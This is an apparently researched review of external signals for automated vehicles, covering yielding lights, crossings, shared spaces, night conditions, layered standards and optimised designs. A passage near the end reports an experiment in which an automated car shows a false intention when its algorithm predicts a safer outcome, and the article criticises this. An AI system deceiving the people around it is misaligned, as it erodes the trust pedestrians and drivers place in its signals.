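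Drivers could also pull out in front of a car marked as self-driving, or refuse to let it merge, because they expect it to back down. In 2016, Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked for this reason. Observers have since seen other road users obstruct automated vehicles in public service. A General Motors patent describes a vehicle that would first respond to hostile behaviour with lights and sounds, then change its route or notify the authorities if the risk increased.

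Hostility towards the company may have little to do with whether the vehicle yields. The Waymo car that a crowd set on fire in San Francisco in February 2024 was easy to recognise from its sensors and branding, without any marker lamp. Removing a small cyan lamp from such a vehicle would do little to protect it.

The worry is more serious for privately owned cars such as Mercedes-Benz's, which otherwise look ordinary. The lamp could be the only clue that the system is driving, so it would help both police and people who want to cut in more than it would on other automated vehicles. Its effect is therefore best measured on these cars. A manufacturer could fit identical lamps to all of them, disable the lamps on a randomly chosen half, and use the cars' sensors to compare how often people cut in or step out in front of each group.

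## Which signals suit which traffic conditions?

A yielding light helps most when neither the rules of the road nor the vehicle's braking has yet made clear who goes first. How often that happens depends on the street, but few researchers have compared streets. Of the 563 publications that Tran and colleagues analysed, 48 covered types of place, such as shared spaces and car parks, 23 covered particular manoeuvres, and 13 covered visibility, for example in low light. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that only four of 31 experiments examined traffic lights or zebra crossings closely, and that 18 did not report the street's width.

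### Crossings with traffic lights, with markings and with neither

At a crossing with traffic lights, pedestrians are mainly unsure about cars that turn across the crossing while the pedestrian light is green, which many countries allow. They can tell little from a car's braking because the car has to slow for the turn whether or not it gives way.

There is very little evidence on which signals suit which traffic conditions. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* lists a 2022 survey in which Eisele and Petzoldt tested icons using pictures of zebra crossings and traffic signals, but a picture cannot show how a car takes a bend. A light linked to braking would be a poor choice near traffic lights, because cars often brake there for the queue. In a 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, some people walked into the path of a car that was slowing for the traffic ahead.

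At a marked crossing without lights, pedestrians usually have priority, but they cannot be sure drivers will yield. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which more than a third of drivers failed to do so at marked crosswalks. On an unmarked road, pedestrians have little reason to expect any car to stop.

This difference affects how much a pedestrian can learn from the same braking and the same light. Suppose that 65% of cars yield at a marked crossing and 5% on an unmarked road, and that a yielding car is ten times as likely as a non-yielding car to slow slightly at a given distance and ten times as likely to have its light on. If the two cues are independent, a pedestrian should estimate the chance of yielding as follows.

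| What the pedestrian has seen | Marked crossing | Unmarked road |
|---|---|---|
| Only the car | 65% | 5% |
| Slight slowing | 95% | 34% |
| Slight slowing and the light | 99% | 84% |

The light adds about 5 percentage points at the marked crossing and 50 on the unmarked road. It is therefore most informative on the unmarked road, but trusting it completely is also most dangerous there, because one car in six with both cues still drives on.

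Researchers have studied marked crossings moderately well, testing text and symbols in animations and running a few trials with real vehicles. The 2024 review of virtual-reality studies reports that people were more inclined to cross at marked crossings. It also reports that when cars had external signals, pedestrian priority affected how accurately, confidently and quickly people interpreted the car's behavior, but this effect varied with the cultural setting. A signal that works at a zebra crossing in one country may therefore need testing again in another.

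The evidence is best for unmarked roads, which most of the experiments on yielding lights used. These experiments support a light whose meaning people have learnt, mainly at intermediate speeds. They provide less evidence on whether such a light would encourage people to cross in places where they shouldn't. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) mentions a concern that people will see less risk in vehicles that stop even where there is no crosswalk. The editorial of *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users* (2024) describes a game-like virtual-reality experiment in which Şahin and colleagues found that people jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles, depending on the risk.

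A car on an unmarked road may also have good reason not to stop. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) therefore included a red warning signal. Participants crossed a virtual road to fetch food from a restaurant, and the nearest crosswalk was too far away, so they had a reason to cross there other than the experimenter's request.

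On a road with several lanes, one car's braking doesn't show what cars in the next lane will do, and *Are eHMIs always helpful?* found that instructions can mislead people badly. For queues, the 2024 review by Tran and colleagues cites a 3D simulation in which a display on the front of a vehicle worked best only when that vehicle was first in its lane. A light visible from the side is a better choice here than a message on the bumper.

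### Slow shared spaces

In a shared space, planners remove kerbs, road markings and traffic lights so that everyone uses the same surface with equal rights. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s (7 km/h) can brake gently and stop within a metre, so pedestrians have little reason to fear for their safety. They may be chatting or looking around, with no plan to cross. They need to know whether they are expected to move and which way the vehicle will go.

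Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, tested whether a signal could suit such a place as well as convey that the vehicle was stopping. They filmed a pedestrian street in Sydney with a 360-degree camera and added a computer-generated passenger pod. Twenty-five people watched in virtual reality as the pod approached at 2 m/s and stopped about 2 m away. Every version had a pulsing cyan light band on the front, which the researchers had explained three days earlier. Three versions added something that pulsed or moved with it:

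- "Glow" lit up the whole body of the pod.
- "Wave" projected luminous waves onto the ground around it.
- "Step" lit up the paving tiles as the pod rolled over them.

Fourteen participants said the additions reassured them by reinforcing the message that the pod was stopping. But eight interpreted "glow" as a demand to get out of the pod's path. One compared it to someone saying "Excuse me, please move". Participants felt significantly less safe with "glow" than with the plain band or "step".

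"Glow" may have seemed demanding because of its color as well as the size of its lit area. After a pilot, Wang and colleagues changed it from cyan to blue so that the band would stand out against it, and participants compared the blue version to police cars and ambulances. A cyan or white version might have seemed less demanding.

"Step" was the favourite of 12 participants. Across all participants, the average rank was 1.84 for "step", 2.32 for "wave", 2.80 for the plain band and 3.04 for "glow", where 1 is best. Wang and colleagues report a statistic of 51 from a Friedman test, a standard test for rankings, but these averages give only about 13. That is still significant, so people preferred some designs to others. However, the advantage of "wave" over the plain band could easily be due to chance.

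Neither "step" nor "wave" made people feel significantly safer than the plain band did. For every design, people who found it more attractive also tended to feel safer (correlations of 0.50 to 0.82), but feeling safe could equally have made the design seem attractive. The benefit was mainly social. Participants called the designs fun, compared them to a local light festival and thought that someone had tried to make the vehicle fit in. Seven said the signals seemed like a deliberate effort to improve their experience of the space.

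People can also read meanings into decoration that nobody intended. Sixteen participants used the designs to judge where the pod was or where it would go, and "step" often seemed to show its planned path. But the tiles lit up only as the pod rolled over them, so it would be wrong to assume the unlit tiles ahead were safe. Lights on the ground should probably show the vehicle's path or stopping point accurately, since people will read them that way.

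A shared space also needs a signal that works from every direction. Tran and colleagues' 2024 review mentions bands around the vehicle and cylindrical displays on the roof. The engineers in *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) chose LED strips for a two-person pod partly because its battery could power them.

### Picking up and dropping off passengers

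When an automated taxi slows near the kerb to stop for a passenger, a pedestrian may think it is letting them cross. Steering towards the kerb usually shows that it is pulling over. Once the taxi has parked, its motion can't warn other road users that it is about to pull out or that a passenger is about to open a door into a cyclist's path.

Ordinary indicators already show that a car is pulling in or out. The remaining danger is a door opening into a cyclist's path. Waymo's door warnings address this, but no published study measures how many cyclists notice them or move aside. A yielding light should stay off while the car is stopping for a passenger, which is another reason not to link it to the brakes.

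The position of the signal matters a great deal around a parked car because people approach from behind and from the side, and no single panel can serve everyone. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) measured which parts of a car are visible in different configurations. Some part of the front fenders was visible in at least half of the recorded variations in seven configurations, compared with five for the front bumper and two for the back bumper.

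### Darkness and bad weather

At night, pedestrians mostly see an approaching car's headlamps and cannot easily see its nose dip or its wheels slow, so they have fewer motion cues. On a wet road, the car may also brake more gently. At 2 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 48 m and about 7 seconds to stop, which gives people more notice but also leaves them unsure for longer whether it will stop. Darkness and gentler braking should both make a signal light more useful, provided people can see it.

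A signal with a fixed brightness will not work both day and night. Suppose a strip of lamps has a surface brightness of 5,000 candelas per square metre and the bodywork reflects 30% of the light falling on it. A matt surface has a brightness of *ρE/π*, where *ρ* is the share of light it reflects and *E* is the light falling on it in lux. In full sun (80,000 lux), the bodywork has a brightness of about 7,600, and the strip's own light is only about 65% as bright. Under street lamps (10 lux), the bodywork's brightness falls to about 1, and the strip is some 5,000 times brighter. It would dazzle people and could hide everything near it.

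The 2026 evaluation method requires signals to adapt their brightness and stay readable in different light, weather, distances and viewing angles, but this requirement is not evidence that any signal does so. On the pod with LED strips, diffuser tubes improved visibility and removed glare from the lights, although the designers observed this in video recordings.

Very few studies have tested how pedestrians respond to external signals in bright sun or in rain and fog at night. The 2024 review of virtual-reality studies found one experiment that compared a sunny day with night-time rain and fog, but it examined how people understood the car's driving. Wang and colleagues used only an early-evening scene. Sunlight has washed out projections and light strips in outdoor daytime trials, so a signal that works in a headset may not work in either extreme.

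### The conditions compared

The table lists the tests for each condition. A test may exist even where the entry is "None identified", because the publications counted by Tran and colleagues include others on visibility and manoeuvres.

| Condition | What motion leaves unclear | Simulated or pictured tests | Tests with real vehicles | Evidence on signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing with traffic lights | Whether a turning car will give way | Icons | None identified | Very weak |
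| Marked crossing without lights | Whether the car will respect priority, until it clearly brakes | Text, symbols, arrows | Signs with icons and sounds; a signal with gentle braking | Moderate |
| Unmarked road | Whether the car will stop at all | Lights, text, a smile | Light bands on a test track | Strong for lights people have learnt |
| Multi-lane road | What cars in other lanes will do | Text, projected crossings | Lights on two vehicles | Moderate, including evidence of harm |
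| Slow shared space | Who should move, and where the vehicle is going | Light bands, projections, lit paving | Roof lights in a car park | Moderate for comfort, weak for behaviour |
| Pick-up and drop-off | Whether the car will pull out or a door will open | None identified | None identified; door warnings in service | Very weak |
| Darkness and bad weather | Much of the braking itself | Understanding of driving, not of a signal | None identified at night | Very weak |

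### A standard set with additions

No single expressive design suits all seven conditions. Tran and colleagues (2026) propose two layers of signals. The first is a small set that every automated vehicle would carry everywhere, to show that it is driving itself and what it intends to do. Standards would fix the permitted colours, brightness, timing, position and rules for switching the signals on. The second layer would add optional signals for particular places, such as shared spaces or logistics yards, or for particular users, such as people with disabilities. Regions where automated vehicles are new could also have more explicit signals at first.

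Suppose an automated taxi takes a passenger from a four-lane arterial road to a shared plaza. Tran and colleagues do not specify the signals for each street, but the evidence suggests an arrangement like this:

| Part of the journey | Standard signals | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial road at 50 km/h | Automation marker lamp, indicators | None |
| Turn at traffic lights | The same, plus a yielding light if the taxi gives way | None |
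| Zebra crossing on a side street | Marker lamp, yielding light | None |
| Plaza at 7 km/h | Marker lamp, yielding light | White line on the ground where the taxi will stop |
| Drop-off at the edge of the plaza | Marker lamp, indicators | Door warning at the side and rear; speech on request |

The yielding light means the same thing on every road, so it also comes on when the taxi stops for someone who steps out on the arterial road. Switching it off on busy roads would avoid inviting people into the next lane, but pedestrians could then no longer take an unlit signal as a hint that a vehicle is not yielding. The blinking band on all four sides of the vehicle, which Colley and colleagues tested on pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, is a plausible candidate for the standard light.

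Additional signals could still confuse people if each manufacturer invents its own. Five manufacturers with three signals each would give pedestrians 15 more to learn, compared with three if the manufacturers agreed. Tran and colleagues recognise this risk and call for companies to coordinate. A useful safeguard would be to let additions repeat the standard message or make it more precise, but never contradict or replace it. Someone who does not understand the white line in the plaza would then miss some detail but could still rely on the yielding light.

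Tran and colleagues support their proposal with the history of turn signals. Regulators control the colour and flashing rate of these signals, but some manufacturers use bulbs and others use sweeping strips of LEDs. This history is better evidence for letting manufacturers vary a signal's style than for letting them add messages. A sweeping indicator still means only that the car is turning, whereas a door warning or a stopping line conveys something new. Regulators would probably have to standardise the meaning of such additions as well.

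The taxi must also identify its surroundings. A map can mark the edge of the plaza but may not show a street market or broken traffic lights. Adapting to individual people is even harder. *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reactive signals, which give the same response each time the vehicle detects a particular situation, from adaptive ones, which vary with the person or surroundings. Its example of an adaptive message is "Take your time, you can cross" for someone with limited mobility.

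They discussed their framework with seven experts. One pointed out that the framework assumed perfect detection, although darkness, bad weather and obstructions limit sensors. Software can also misjudge age or mobility, particularly for groups underrepresented in its training data. Inferring a disability raises questions of privacy and consent, and a tailored message could stereotype the person it is meant to help. Adding signals based on location, or at a person's request, avoids most of these problems. When detection is uncertain, the vehicle can fall back on the standard set of signals.

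### Signals that respond to each encounter

Another approach varies when the signal appears. The system in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* displays one only if the car and the pedestrian seem to have conflicting intentions. It calculates how strongly the pedestrian would have to accelerate to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

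Here *T* is the time the car will take to reach that point, and *d* and *v* are the pedestrian's distance from it and speed. If the car is 4 seconds away and the pedestrian is 3 m away, walking at 1.4 m/s, *a* is about −0.3 m/s². The pedestrian would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the car, so they are probably going first. If they are standing still, *a* is about +0.4 m/s², and they are probably waiting. The system does the same calculation for the car. It stays dark if one is going and the other is waiting, and displays a signal if both are waiting or both are going.

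The researchers set the boundaries using 275 drone-filmed encounters at urban junctions without traffic lights. The resulting models classified intentions correctly about 95% of the time. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality test with 32 people and a car travelling at 25 km/h. Compared with a signal that always came on at 25 m, the selective signal made people's decisions about 13% more efficient, whether or not the car yielded. It reduced visual distraction by 17% when the car yielded and the number of signals by 40% when it did not, with no overall loss of safety.

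That is a promising result for busy streets, where constant signalling wears people out. However, an unlit signal becomes ambiguous, because it could mean either that the car is not yielding or that it is yielding and the system predicts the pedestrian already knows. The test did not show how people would cope with this ambiguity after months of encountering both these cars and cars that always signal. The 275 training encounters also took place at junctions, so the boundaries may not suit a plaza where people stand around without intending to cross.

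Letting software choose the message is riskier. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that translates the vehicle's decisions into natural language, so the wording can vary with the situation. Its developers tested it in a simulator. Readers would not have to learn a code, but they would have to read each message afresh. Ye and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues on left turns in front of an automated car, in which the car could display a false intention if the algorithm predicted a safer outcome. The results gave some support to such deception in hazardous encounters, but it could make encounters less efficient when drivers trusted the signal less. Frequent deception, even if well meant, would undermine a standard signal that everyone relies on.

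### Designs tuned by repeated ratings

The layered proposal does not specify how large, bright or loud each signal should be. In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings to choose such details. Their design had nine adjustable features: three colour components, opacity, blinking rate, width, height, vertical position and the loudness of a voice saying "Stopping". Even five settings per feature would give almost 2 million combinations, far too many to test.

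One study used Bayesian optimisation to narrow the search for suitable designs. Each of 37 participants crossed the same two-lane virtual road 20 times, with a different design each time. After every crossing, they rated trust, predictability, mental demand, perceived safety, acceptance and appearance, and the software recorded how soon they started to cross. The first five designs were the same for everyone. After that, a statistical model used each person's earlier results to choose the next design, either a variation on one that had done well or something unlike the earlier designs. The researchers then kept the designs that no other design beat on one measure without doing worse on another.

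Perceived safety rose over the 20 rounds, while mental demand and crossing times fell. Participants were pleased with their final design (6.0 out of 7). The study had no comparison group that crossed 20 times with a fixed design, and the researchers accept that practice probably explains part of the increase in perceived safety. For 34 of the 37 participants, the designs the researchers kept included at least one of the five initial ones, so personal tuning may have added less than the final ratings suggest.

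The successful designs tended to cover much of the car's front, blink about three times a second and speak fairly loudly. The researchers recommend cyan as a starting point because similar shades kept appearing, but many of the preferred colours must have been much paler than cyan or different altogether. Pure cyan contains no red, while the red component in about three-quarters of the successful designs was at least 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

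These settings suit the road on which people chose them, but they can be a bad choice on a nearby street. In Wang and colleagues' plaza, lighting up the whole vehicle made some people feel that it was ordering them aside, and a loud voice would probably be just as unwelcome there. The fast blinking also fits poorly with Xiao and colleagues' finding that rapid animations discourage people from crossing.

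Tuning a design for one condition took 55 minutes, so tuning it separately for all seven would take each person more than six hours. Individual designs would also be impractical on a vehicle's bodywork, because everyone nearby sees the same signal. Optimisation would be more useful within a standard. Regulators would fix the colour and meaning, and researchers would tune brightness, size and volume for groups of people in each setting. They would start with night-time streets and drop-off points, where designers have almost no evidence to guide them.
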